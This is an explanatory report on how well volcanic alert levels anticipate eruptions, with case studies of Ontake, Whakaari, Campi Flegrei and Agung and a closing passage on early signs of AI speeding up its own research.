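Scientists raised the alert level before only about one in five of the eruptions in the largest study of the question. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with the dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries. By the same measure, Japan has done much better and Alaska slightly worse. But these figures depend heavily on what counts as an eruption, a warning and a success.

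### 194 eruptions in 11 countries

Winson and colleagues started with 291 eruptions. They kept those between 1990 and 2013 at volcanoes that already had an alert scale and an unbroken record of levels. Italy and Iceland are missing because their observatories did not publish levels or the team could not get the data. For each eruption, the team followed the level from 30 days before the start until the end. They also looked for alerts that no eruption followed, which gave six patterns in all:

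| Pattern | What happened to the level | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not change before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | It first went up after the eruption had begun | 76 |
| Premature | It went up, then came down again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | It went up beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 |
| Timely | It went up in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 |
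| Unrest without eruption | It went up and came down, with no eruption in the next 30 days | about 59 |

The paper does not state the last number, but its percentages imply it.

Of the 194 eruptions Winson and colleagues studied, 38 had an alert level that went up beforehand and stayed up (the "Almost" and "Timely" categories combined). They give this as 19 percent, though it is closer to 20. Only 5 percent of the eruptions began with the alert at a suitably high level. In 151 cases, or 78 percent, the eruption started before anyone had raised the level.

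They also give a much more favorable figure of 55 percent for the share of alerts that were appropriate. They count an alert without an eruption as a success, because the volcano was restless and the level described it correctly. That adds about 59 successes to the 38. They also leave out the 75 "Missed" eruptions, because scientists issued no alert for them. That leaves 97 successes among about 178 alerts, or 55 percent. Including the 75 eruptions would lower the share to 38 percent, so leaving out these worst failures accounts for a good part of the improvement from 19 to 55 percent.

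Neither figure covers unrest that faded without an eruption or a change in alert level. Winson and colleagues could not count these episodes, but they suspect there were many. Some were probably too slight to need an alert. In others, scientists may have overlooked unrest that they should have reported under their own scale.

### Which eruptions are easier to anticipate?

Scientists anticipated larger eruptions more often than smaller ones. Volcanologists rank eruptions from 0 to 8 on the volcanic explosivity index, mainly by how much material they throw out. Among eruptions ranked 2 or below, 3 percent had a "Timely" alert, compared with 12 percent of those ranked 3. The study included only six eruptions ranked 4 or higher, too few to show a trend. A large body of magma usually causes stronger and longer unrest than a small steam explosion does.

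Scientists had raised the alert level before 29 percent of eruptions at closed-vent volcanoes but only 15 percent at open-vent ones. An open-vent volcano erupts often and leaks gas continuously, so magma can reach the surface without breaking much rock. A closed-vent volcano may be quiet for decades or centuries, and magma then has to force its way up. A larger share of alerts at closed vents also ended without an eruption, 42 percent compared with 28 percent at open vents, perhaps because magma often rises and stalls several times before it reaches the surface.

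Scientists raised the alert level before a larger share of eruptions at volcanoes with better monitoring. They did so before 14 percent of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and before 43 percent at those with three or four seismometers plus instruments for ground movement and gas. However, Winson and colleagues used the most recent information about each network, so some of the instruments may have been installed after the eruptions.

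Some late alerts were deliberate. When Sinabung, in Indonesia, sent ash 7 to 10 kilometers up in 2013, scientists kept the alert below the highest level because few people on the ground were in danger. They waited to raise it until a lava dome near the summit was likely to collapse, so that the highest level would come when people needed to evacuate. Such a decision looks the same as a mistake in a study that compares only dates.

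### Japan's hits, false alarms and misses

Takagi and Yamasato reviewed 69 periods of unrest at 18 Japanese volcanoes between December 2007 and March 2025. They looked only at the step from Level 1 to Level 2 or higher, which counts as an official volcanic warning. They found 14 hits, in which an eruption followed the warning; 10 misses, in which the eruption came first; and 45 false alarms.

They combined these numbers into a threat score, a measure that weather forecasters use for rare events such as heavy rain:

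threat score = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

14 / (14 + 45 + 10) = 14 / 69 = 0.20

A perfect record scores 1, and a record with no hits scores 0. The formula leaves out quiet periods in which officials correctly gave no warning. Volcanoes are quiet most of the time, so counting those periods would make almost any system look excellent.

The score treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If Japan had had 10 false alarms and 45 misses, the score would still have been 0.20, but hikers would have been in far more danger. Two other fractions are more useful to someone who has to act on a warning:

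- Officials issued 59 warnings, and an eruption followed 14 of them, or 24 percent.
- There were 24 periods with an eruption, and officials had given a warning before 14 of them, or 58 percent.

So a Japanese warning is usually a false alarm, but most eruptions come after a warning, as one would expect from the agency's cautious criteria. However, the numbers combine results from before and after the agency revised those criteria.

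Takagi and Yamasato also counted days instead of periods of unrest, since some volcanoes stay at a raised level for years. This lowered the overall score to 0.14. Sakurajima, which erupts often, scored 0.59, with eruptions on 3,761 of 6,331 days. Satsuma-Iojima scored 0.002, with eruptions on only 6 of 3,933 days. Takagi and Yamasato suspect that officials are too slow to lower the level at volcanoes that rarely erupt. Sakurajima's high score also shows little forecasting skill, since an eruption there is easy to predict on most days.

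### Fifty-three eruptions in Alaska

Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, examined their own observatory's record for 53 eruptions between 1989 and 2017. The observatory gave a formal warning before 9 of them, or 17 percent. It announced 34 only after they had begun, and gave no notice of the other 10 at the time. The last of those 10 was in 2002.

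Many Alaskan volcanoes are remote and have no seismometers of their own. The observatory forecast 7 of 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working local network, but only 2 of 32 at the others. The gap is wider than in Winson and colleagues' data, probably in part because Cameron and colleagues checked which instruments were working at the time. One of those two forecasts was for Kasatochi in 2008, where the earthquakes were strong enough to register on other islands. The warning came about 18 hours before a large eruption.

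The observatory did best at volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. Where these had a local network, it forecast all four large eruptions, including Redoubt's in 2009, which it forecast 130 days ahead. At monitored volcanoes that erupted more often, it forecast only 3 of 16. Pavlof has erupted seven times since the observatory opened, and scientists have never forecast the start. Even with a dense seismic network close to the vent, Okmok showed less than two hours of clear earthquake activity before a large eruption in 2008.

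Cameron and colleagues also examined 31 cases in which scientists first raised a monitored volcano from green to yellow. An eruption followed in 6 cases and was already under way in 8. The other 17 ended with no eruption or an uncertain one.

### Why the three records are hard to compare

The table below puts the three studies on the same scale by counting every raised level without an eruption as a false alarm, even though Winson and Cameron do not.

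| | 11 countries | Japan | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions, or periods with one | 194 | 24 | 53 |
| Level raised beforehand | 38 (20%) | 14 (58%) | 9 (17%) |
| Raised level, no eruption | about 59 | 45 | 24 |
| Threat score | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Winson and colleagues' 19 percent is a share of eruptions, and the corresponding Japanese figure is 58 percent. Takagi and Yamasato describe their threat score of 0.20 as consistent with the 19 percent, but the similarity is a coincidence because the threat score also counts false alarms.

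Even the figures in the table measure somewhat different things. Japan's Level 2 means that an eruption is possible, so a Level 2 without an eruption is a false alarm. Yellow in Alaska means only that unrest is above background. Cameron and colleagues therefore call an alert false only if scientists raised it to red and no eruption followed, which happened once, at Spurr in 1992. The 23 other cases in the table were mostly accurate reports of unrest.

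The studies also count eruptions differently. In Alaska, activity after a gap of at least 90 days counts as a new eruption. Under that rule, Cleveland, a volcano in the Aleutians, erupted 12 times between 2005 and 2017, often while scientists kept it at yellow or orange for months or years. Counting each of these as a successful forecast would have greatly improved Alaska's record, so Cameron and colleagues treated them as one long eruption that scientists had failed to forecast. The Japanese study counts periods of unrest, each of which can include many explosions.

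Every Japanese volcano with alert levels also has instruments that the agency watches around the clock, while most of the Alaskan eruptions were at volcanoes that had no local network at the time. The samples also overlap, since Winson and colleagues' data include Japan and 20 events in Alaska. Japan probably does issue warnings before a higher share of its eruptions, but these studies can't show how much of the difference comes from better instruments, more cautious criteria or the method of counting.

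### Ontake, 2014: a level that stayed too low

Ontake erupted at 11:52 a.m. on September 27, 2014, a sunny Saturday at the height of the autumn colors, when its summit was crowded with hikers. The Japan Meteorological Agency had the volcano at Level 1 and raised it to Level 3 at 12:36, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Understanding and Being Prepared for “Volcanoes”* (2024). By then, rocks from the eruption had already fallen. Of the first 47 people confirmed dead, 46 had died of injuries from flying rocks. In all, 58 people died and 5 are still missing.

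The Japan Meteorological Agency classes the eruption as small and phreatic, like every other eruption at Ontake since 1979, but even a small eruption can kill dozens of people standing beside the crater.

The agency had detected an increase in volcanic earthquakes before the eruption, but it kept the alert level at 1, partly because the ground had not moved, according to a Mainichi report quoted in Overlawyered's *Japan* (2017). The keyword for Level 1 was then "Normal", which gave hikers no reason to stay away. Level 2 would have called for closing the area around the crater. The agency has since replaced "Normal" with a phrase warning that activity may increase.

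Relatives of five victims sued the national and prefectural governments in January 2017 and blamed Nagano Prefecture for failing to repair broken seismographs, The Japan Times (2017) reported. Their main argument, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan, was that the increase in earthquakes had met the agency's own criteria for Level 2. Discover's *Victims’ Families Sue Japan for Failing to Warn of Eruption*, however, argued that volcanologists had made a reasonable judgment from incomplete evidence.

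In July 2022 a district court found that agency officials had breached their duty of care by keeping the alert at Level 1 without giving enough thought to data that might have pointed to an eruption. It awarded no damages because it believed the authorities could not have closed the mountain in time even if the agency had raised the level. In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court also rejected the claim and overturned the finding of a breach, as Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths* reports.

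According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, the High Court held that the choice of Level 1 would be unlawful only if it was markedly unreasonable, given what volcanologists knew at the time and the nature of the officials' work. That standard allows for considerable error, and the court did not rule that Level 1 had been the right choice. The families appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case was still pending in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*.

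The government also responded by changing the law on active volcanoes, which since 2015 has covered hikers as well as residents and required local governments to set up the councils that plan evacuations. Authorities around Ontake built shelters and installed loudspeakers near the summit. They reopened the last closed section of the summit trail in July 2023.

### Whakaari, 2019: a raised level that stopped no tours

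Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano 48 kilometers off the coast of New Zealand's North Island. On December 9, 2019, its alert level had been at 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 for three weeks, and tour companies were still taking visitors onto the crater floor. At 2:11 p.m. a phreatic eruption sent a cloud of hot ash and gas across the crater in less than a minute. Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died and the other 25 were seriously injured.

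The High Court judgment *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025) describes what scientists had said beforehand. GNS Science, which monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, raised the alert level from 1 to 2 on November 18. It warned in a bulletin that eruptions might be becoming "more likely than normal" and could come with little or no notice. But the same day, a GNS volcanologist told a radio station that tour groups could still visit. GNS also told an official that the increase in activity was very small and that visitors faced no higher risk.

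In bulletins on November 25 and December 3, GNS repeated that an eruption might be more likely, but also said that the mud spurting from the vents was no hazard to visitors at its current strength. On the evening of December 8, instruments recorded a large spike in seismic energy. The volcanologist Stephen Sparks later testified that the spike signaled a higher chance of eruption. GNS drafted another bulletin the next day, still at Level 2, but the volcano erupted before GNS released it.

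New Zealand's Level 2 means "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest". GNS says that the levels are not forecasts and that an eruption can happen at any of them. Whakaari erupted at Level 1 in April 2016, and hot ash swept over 95 percent of the tourist trail, which was empty because it was night. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reports that three days after the 2019 disaster, GNS lowered the level back to 2 on the same day that its volcanologists put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50 to 60 percent.

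Level 2 also did not require anyone to close the island. The regional emergency managers had a response plan with tasks for each level and ways to restrict access. But the plan left them to decide, after consulting GNS, the police and the tour operators, when the danger had become too great. Nobody had agreed on a probability or a reading at which the tours would stop.

Under Winson and colleagues' method, the Whakaari eruption would count as "Almost", one of their two successful categories, because the alert level rose beforehand and stayed up. Raising the level at Ontake, which officials did not do, would have led to closures, whereas raising it at Whakaari left the decision to tour companies. A study that counts only whether the level rose in time therefore cannot show whether it protected anyone.

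The workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, charged 13 defendants. Six pleaded guilty, including all the companies that ran walking tours. GNS also pleaded guilty, but only to a charge about the safety of its own workers, and the court dismissed the other charge against it. The court also dismissed the charges against six more defendants, including the national emergency agency.

The remaining defendant was Whakaari Management, the company that leased the island and sold licenses to the tour operators. A judge convicted it in 2023, fined it NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million to the victims. Justice Moore quashed the conviction in February 2025, according to the High Court of New Zealand's summary (2025). Moore found that granting access alone did not give the company control over the tours, and that the company could reasonably rely on the public agencies to assess the danger.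 The other convictions stand, according to Natalie Akoorie of the broadcaster RNZ. Moore decided who had a legal duty to keep the tours safe, so the judgment does not settle whether Level 2 was too low.

In a separate review in 2021, the lawyer David Laurenson criticized the regulator, WorkSafe, much more strongly. WorkSafe had approved the main tour company based on safety audits that lacked the necessary expertise in volcanoes. The technical expert for the first audit was a mountain guide. The helicopter companies were not registered at all, although WorkSafe had known since at least 2014 that some operators might be unregistered.

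The prosecution also made the volcano harder to monitor. After WorkSafe laid the charges, Whakaari Management withdrew GNS's permission to land, and by early 2025 scientists still could not maintain their instruments there. Whakaari remains active. SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reported the end of its latest eruption in early November 2026.

### Should scientists raise levels more freely?

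Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise levels "freely", while the science is still uncertain. They point out that their data contain 151 "Missed" and "Too late" alerts but only 5 "Premature" ones. This comparison makes the advice look safer than it is, because "Premature" includes only alerts that scientists lowered before an eruption occurred. It leaves out the main drawback of raising levels freely, which is alerts that no eruption follows. There were about 59 of those.

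Japan offers a better test, because its criteria already favor early warnings. It has had 45 false alarms and 14 hits, or about three to one. Over more than 17 years and 18 restless volcanoes, that is roughly one false alarm per volcano every seven years. Most of the false alarms closed only the area around a crater. By the cost-loss rule, with a 24 percent chance of an eruption, such a closure is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is at least a little over four times its cost, as it easily is when the crater is full of hikers.

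Officials could probably justify lower thresholds. Suppose the change caught five of the ten misses but doubled the false alarms to 90. Only 5 of the 50 extra warnings, or 10 percent, would be right. Closing a summit trail would still be worth it in most cases, even though the threat score would fall from 0.20 to 0.17.

This reasoning doesn't extend to evacuating a town. Most of the eruptions that followed Japanese warnings were dangerous only near the crater, so the chance of one that reaches people's homes is far below 24 percent. Japan has separate criteria for Levels 4 and 5 for this reason, and officials have rarely used either. Scientists can issue the lower levels readily if the higher ones still require strong evidence. This works less well in a country like New Zealand, where visitors have to guess how worried they should be when the level is low.

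Raising alert levels more readily also can't help when scientists have no warning signs to act on. Of the 44 Alaskan eruptions that scientists failed to forecast, 30 were at volcanoes without a local seismic network. Most of the other 14 gave no earthquake signal that the instruments could detect in advance. At those volcanoes, seismometers closer to the vent would help more than a greater willingness to raise the alert level.

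## What happens when an alert lasts for months or years?

A raised alert level causes hardship every day it lasts. Hotels stand empty, farmers can't reach their fields, and evacuees sleep in schools. Lowering the level ends most of this hardship, but if the volcano then erupts, people who have just gone home may die. Officials often have to decide many times whether to lower the level, with little new evidence beyond another quiet week.

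### Why a level should be harder to lower than to raise

Suppose an observatory raises the level at 50 earthquakes a day and lowers it whenever the count drops below 50. Daily counts of 48, 53, 47 and 55 would change the level three times in four days, too often for anyone to run an evacuation. Observatories avoid this by requiring much weaker activity before they lower a level, say 20 earthquakes a day, and by adding a stand-down period. The stand-down period was 72 hours or a week on Pinatubo's first scale, and it is about 30 days at Asamayama.

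Caution also makes sense because a sudden lull can mean that a conduit is blocked and pressure is building, and because a second evacuation is expensive. For example, moving a town out again might cost $20 million, and each day away might cost $1 million. If officials send people home on the third quiet day and the unrest returns on the tenth, they save $7 million but must spend $20 million. If the lull lasts two months, sending people home early saves far more than a second evacuation costs.

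The cost-loss rule can be applied one day at a time to find out when waiting stops being worthwhile. On Guadeloupe, the evacuation cost about $3.2 million a day, and on the earlier assumptions it would have prevented a loss of $36.8 billion in a large eruption:

$3.2 million / $36.8 billion = 0.000087, or about 1 in 11,500

Each extra day was therefore worth its cost if the chance of a sudden large eruption that day was above 1 in 11,500. Nobody can confidently estimate a daily chance that small. A fixed waiting period is a crude substitute for such an estimate, but scientists can agree on it before a crisis, when no one is pressing them to reopen a town.

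### Long Valley: a notice that angered a ski town

Long Valley, in eastern California, is a caldera, a broad basin formed when the ground collapsed during a huge eruption about 760,000 years ago. The ski resort of Mammoth Lakes lies inside it. *A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information in the Long Valley* (Hill, 2002) reports that in May 1980 an earthquake swarm there included four shocks of magnitude 6, and the middle of the caldera rose 25 centimeters.

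At the time, USGS used three alert levels for all geologic hazards: notice, watch and warning. It issued a watch for damaging earthquakes that month and a "notice of potential volcanic hazard" in May 1982. With a notice, the lowest level, USGS asked people only to make sensible preparations.

Residents of Mammoth Lakes first read about the 1982 volcano alert in a newspaper, just before the Memorial Day weekend. Nobody ordered an evacuation, and the volcano did not erupt. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022) describes threatening messages left in scientists' cars and restaurant signs telling geologists they were not welcome. Dozens of businesses reportedly closed, real estate agents claimed sales had fallen by as much as half, and about 40 percent of residents, more than 2,000 people, were said to have left within two years.

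It is hard to know how much of this the notice caused. The United States was in a recession in 1982, and the figures often came from people who blamed the scientists. In *Earthquake and Volcano Hazard Notices*, Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990) found that the notices had not reduced the number of visitors but had affected investment, and that homeowners believed their houses had lost value. This contradicts the article's statement that tourism plummeted. But a town that depends partly on building and selling holiday homes can be badly hurt even if skiers keep coming.

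USGS later replaced the scheme at Long Valley. It published a response plan in 1991, and by 1997 it had worked out a color scale with California's emergency services office. In the version of 2002, the colors ran from green, for no immediate risk, to red, for an eruption under way. Three changes bear directly on what went wrong in 1982:

- Green covered weak, minor and even moderate-to-strong unrest, so scientists could step up their work without alarming the town.
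- Each condition expired after a set time unless the unrest renewed it, so a level could not simply be left in place.
- Scientists had messages ready for each change of color, and the plan had them phone the state's emergency center, as USGS's *Appendix E. Sample Messages Accompanying Changes in Color Codes* sets out.

A drawback of the first change is that residents get less time to prepare once the color does change, because moderate-to-strong unrest still counts as green. David Hill, the scientist in charge, tried to make up for this with years of visits, pamphlets and talks, and relations slowly improved. Under today's national scale, Long Valley is at Normal.

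### Campi Flegrei: yellow for fourteen years

Campi Flegrei is a caldera on the western edge of Naples that last erupted in 1538. The ground there rises and sinks over years, a movement Italians call bradyseism, and earthquakes accompany the rise.

Between 1982 and 1984 the ground at Pozzuoli, a port in the middle of the caldera, rose by about 1.8 meters. After a magnitude 4 earthquake in October 1983 added to the damage, the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of the town. The uplift stopped at the end of 1984 without an eruption, but many evacuees never went back, because the state had built them a new district on the outskirts. The Civil Protection Department's *The current crisis* gives damaged buildings as the main reason for the evacuation. That danger was real whether or not magma was rising, so it would be a little unfair to call the evacuation a false alarm.

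The ground at Campi Flegrei began to rise again in 2005. Italy's civil protection officials raised the alert from green to yellow in 2012 and have renewed it ever since, after regular meetings with scientists. Earthquakes became stronger from 2023. That November, ANSA's *Level of alert in Campi Flegrei may have to be raised* (2023) reported that the alert might soon go up again. The government's expert commission had found more evidence that deep magma was driving the crisis, but no proof that the magma was rising, so it advised keeping the alert at yellow while preparing to raise it.

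A yellow that lasts for more than a decade tells residents very little about whether things are getting worse. In October 2025 the department therefore divided yellow and orange into two states each. The new scale, from Civil Protection Department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025), also gives a rough chance of eruption and an expected duration:

| Color and state | Chance of leading to an eruption | Expected duration |
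|---|---|---|
| Green, quiescent | Very low | Cannot be defined |
| Yellow, low unrest | Low | Cannot be defined |
| Yellow, medium unrest | Medium-low | Cannot be defined |
| Orange, high unrest | Medium | Weeks, months or years |
| Orange, very high unrest | Medium-high | Weeks, months or years |
| Red, pre-eruptive | Very high | Hours or days |

The Civil Protection Department rated the unrest at the Phlegraean Fields volcano as medium. A red alert would mean evacuating about 500,000 people, according to the department's *Phlegraean Fields*. The prime minister has to announce the emergency phases that go with orange and red alerts.

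On July 31, 2026, soon after the new scale was introduced, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck about 3 kilometers down, cutting power and stopping trains, according to Reuters' *Magnitude 4.7 quake strikes near Italy’s Naples, causing outages and damage* (2026). The scale's table lists earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 to 5 under very high unrest, two states above the one in force. But the level stayed at yellow because scientists saw nothing to suggest an imminent eruption, Sky TG24's *Campi Flegrei, possono arrivare scosse più forti?* (2026) reported the next day. Within a week of the earthquake, the authorities had cleared 89 buildings containing 525 homes, according to Ottopagine's *Campi Flegrei, 89 edifici sgomberati* (2026).

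That was probably the right reading of the table, which describes a whole pattern of signs. Very high unrest also requires rapid uplift. The ground had been rising by only about 10 millimeters a month since February, compared with more than 30 at the worst times of earlier years. Still, a resident who looked up the earthquake in the table could easily have concluded that officials were ignoring their own scale.

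By late November the total uplift at Campi Flegrei since 2005 was roughly 1.7 meters. Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), issued on December 1, reports 102 earthquakes in a week, none above magnitude 2.4. More carbon dioxide was coming out of the ground at one site, but the observatory saw no sign of a significant change in the short term.

### Agung: lowered 23 days too soon

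Mount Agung, on the Indonesian island of Bali, erupted in 1963, killing more than 1,000 people, and then stayed quiet for over fifty years. *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)* (Syahbana, Kasbani and colleagues, 2019) is an account of its renewed activity by the scientists who responded to it. In September 2017, Agung's alert level rose in eight days from Level 2 to Level 4, the top of Indonesia's four-level scale.

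| Date | Level | Exclusion zone, from the summit |
|---|---|---|
| September 14, 2017 | 2 | 3 km |
| September 18 | 3 | 6 km, or 7.5 km in some directions |
| September 22 | 4 | 9 km, or 12 km |
| October 29 | 3 | 6 km, or 7.5 km |
| November 26 | 4 | 8 km, or 10 km |
| January 4, 2018 | 4 | 6 km |
| February 10 | 3 | 4 km |

On September 22, 2017, instruments at Mount Agung recorded more than 800 earthquakes. About 140,000 people left, half of them from outside the exclusion zone, but the volcano had not erupted by late October. According to AHA Centre's *Indonesia, Mt. Agung update* (2017), Indonesia's disaster agency thought by then that the losses, mostly in tourism and finance, might reach $147 million, which is about $4 million a day.

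Earthquakes fell sharply on October 20, and nine days later the scientists lowered the level to 3. Agung began to erupt on November 21. Larger explosions started on November 25, and the level returned to 4 about a day and a half later.

In hindsight, the lull was part of the magma's ascent. Earthquakes were fewer but had started to move closer to the summit, and in early November the shaking slowly began to strengthen overall. The team did not receive the satellite analysis showing where the magma had gone until February 2018. The scientists drew up event trees on October 17 and November 15, but none between the drop in earthquakes and the decision to lower the alert level.

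Counted from October 20, a two-week stand-down period like the one on Pinatubo's revised scale would have ended on November 3. A thirty-day period would have ended on November 19, two days before Agung's first explosion. Only a rule like Asamayama's, where the month begins once all the signs have gone, would have kept Agung at Level 4 until then, because there were still about 300 earthquakes a day in early November. It would also have kept some 140,000 people away for a second month, without anyone knowing when they could return.

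Lowering the level did less harm than the dates suggest, because Level 3 still kept people at least 6 kilometers from the summit and the lava stayed inside the crater. This was partly luck, though. In 1963 pyroclastic flows ran as far as 14 kilometers, and a similar eruption on November 21 would have reached villages that officials had reopened.

### Santorini: one island, two reactions

Santorini, a Greek island popular with tourists, is the rim of a flooded caldera. In January 2011, earthquakes increased beneath the caldera's central islands and the ground began to swell. *Evolution of Santorini Volcano dominated by episodic and rapid fluxes of melt from depth* (Parks et al., 2012) reports 8 to 14 centimeters of swelling and attributes it to 10 to 20 million cubic meters of new magma. Foreign governments worried about evacuating their citizens from a small island, and Britain asked for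 rapid estimates of the chance of an eruption. There was no evacuation, most of the earthquakes were small, and the unrest died away during 2012.

In late January 2025 a much stronger swarm began under the sea northeast of the island. Of the roughly 15,500 residents and a few winter workers and visitors, more than 11,000 left by ferry and plane within about a week. Officials closed schools and declared a state of emergency on February 6 but did not order people to leave. The largest shock, on February 10, was about magnitude 5.3. The swarm then weakened, and people came back over the following weeks.

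Isken and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Volcanic crisis reveals coupled magma system at Santorini and Kolumbo* that about 300 million cubic meters of magma had risen and stopped roughly 4 kilometers below the seabed. That is at least 15 times as much as in 2011 and 2012, but the magma stopped slightly too deep to count as a failed eruption in the strict sense.

The two episodes ended in the same way, but the first lasted more than a year and hardly disturbed daily life, while the second emptied much of the island in days because people could feel the ground shake. When officials leave such a departure voluntary, they avoid a difficult decision later about lifting an order, but they can't be sure that the people most at risk will leave.

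### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Scientists often worry that "crying wolf" will make people ignore later warnings, but volcanologists have hardly tested this. The 1992 survey around Pinatubo took place too early to show the effect of five months at Level 5. On Guadeloupe, researchers found lasting distrust of officials after the 1976 evacuation, but people there have not faced another evacuation order, and those who express distrust may still leave when the volcano erupts.

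Agung's first evacuation had lasted five weeks without an eruption, yet about 70,600 people were still in shelters at Level 4 in early January 2018. That July, when the volcano threw glowing rock 2 to 3 kilometers from the crater, thousands of people left homes outside the 4-kilometer exclusion zone. The earlier wait had clearly not led them to ignore the volcano. But by then they could see and hear it erupting, so their leaving is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a warning while it was quiet.

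Tornado warnings in the United States provide far more data, since about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

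Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking shelter. People didn't know the share and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Respondents may have overstated how readily they took shelter. The casualty figures don't rely on self-reports, but they can't show that people died because they had stopped believing warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

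Hurricane evacuations are a closer match to volcanic ones. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996, and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people left. Most relied on their own judgment of the storm and their house. But a hurricane evacuation usually lasts only a few days, and nobody has shown that false alarms have as little influence after people have spent three months in a shelter.

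People's response to a warning may depend more on how forecasters explain it than on how often they are wrong. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave volunteers advice each night on whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. The volunteers followed the advice less when it produced many false alarms. Cutting the false alarms slightly made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing improved their trust and their decisions. Bernknopf and colleagues recommended a similar approach for hazard notices after studying Mammoth Lakes.

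The studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect exists but is usually modest, and that observatories should not keep an alert level low merely for fear of it. It is less clear whether the effect stays modest after a long, expensive alarm. Losing a month's income is harder on a family than spending twenty minutes in a cellar, and the family may sensibly refuse to risk that loss again even if it trusts the scientists completely.

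### Making a long alert bearable

Officials can let some people go home without lowering the alert level. At Agung in January 2018, they cut the exclusion zone to 6 kilometers but kept the volcano at Level 4. IRD's *Eruption of the Mount Agung volcano* explains that this allowed some residents to return while the most dangerous ground stayed closed. Officials might have done something similar in October 2017 instead of lowering the level. Half the evacuees had come from outside the zone, so sending only them home would have eased much of the burden and left the warning in place. But partial reopening depends on knowing how far an eruption would reach, and at Pinatubo the scientists' worst case turned out to be too small.

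Daytime access, which Guadeloupe allowed from September 1976, lets people earn a living in the evacuated zone but sleep somewhere safer. People there could be in the zone for about half the day, so if an eruption was equally likely at any hour, this roughly halved the risk compared with a full return. The reduction was probably larger, since people who are awake and near a vehicle can leave quickly. Daytime access is a good compromise when a dangerous eruption would give an hour or two of warning, but a poor one close to a crater that can explode without warning, as Ontake did just before noon while hikers were on the mountain.

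Finer steps like those at Campi Flegrei can show that unrest has worsened without forcing officials to start a larger response. They work only if people can tell the steps apart. Medium unrest there allows "sporadic" earthquakes between magnitude 4 and 4.5, while high unrest has "repeated" ones, and two scientists could easily disagree about which level the third such earthquake in a year indicates. More steps can also lead people to expect a volcano to move through them in order, but the Civil Protection Department's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025) provides for a jump straight to red from any level.

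Publishing the reasons for an alert level takes almost no effort, and it lets people check whether those reasons still hold. The Italian commission kept the level at yellow because there was no proof of rising magma, so residents know that such proof would change its decision. The announcement at Agung was less complete. When the level was lowered in October 2017, Kasbani of Indonesia's volcanology center said that the data "consistently shows a decline", according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Mt. Agung Alert Status Lowered*. Syahbana and colleagues later gave a second reason, that people had already been away for a month. It was legitimate to consider this, but residents deciding whether to sleep at home needed to know that the level had come down partly because the evacuation was hard to sustain.

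Governments can also make a long alert less costly and dangerous. In November 2026 Italy published a decree for Campi Flegrei that provides a billion euros over ten years, including contributions for housing (Montagna, 2026, *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei*). Stronger houses would protect people from the earthquakes, which have done all the damage so far, though they would not survive a pyroclastic flow. Stronger houses would also make it easier for officials to keep the alert at yellow for as long as the evidence supports it.

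## What are the early signs that AI is speeding up its own development?

AI self-acceleration means that AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, report that their researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It is harder to tell whether AI is improving faster as a result, because each sign can have another cause, as with signs of unrest at a volcano.

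People who discuss this often run together three different claims:

- AI does more of the research work.
- Research goes faster.
- The speed-up feeds on itself, so that each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner.

AI can do much more of the work without speeding up research much. Suppose writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The project still takes 64 days, so research goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Researchers spend most of those 64 days waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

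AI can also speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work as the last one, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress keeps accelerating. If it needs three times as much work, it takes 50% longer to arrive, and progress slows despite the better tools.

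### More code and more agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote much of it. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

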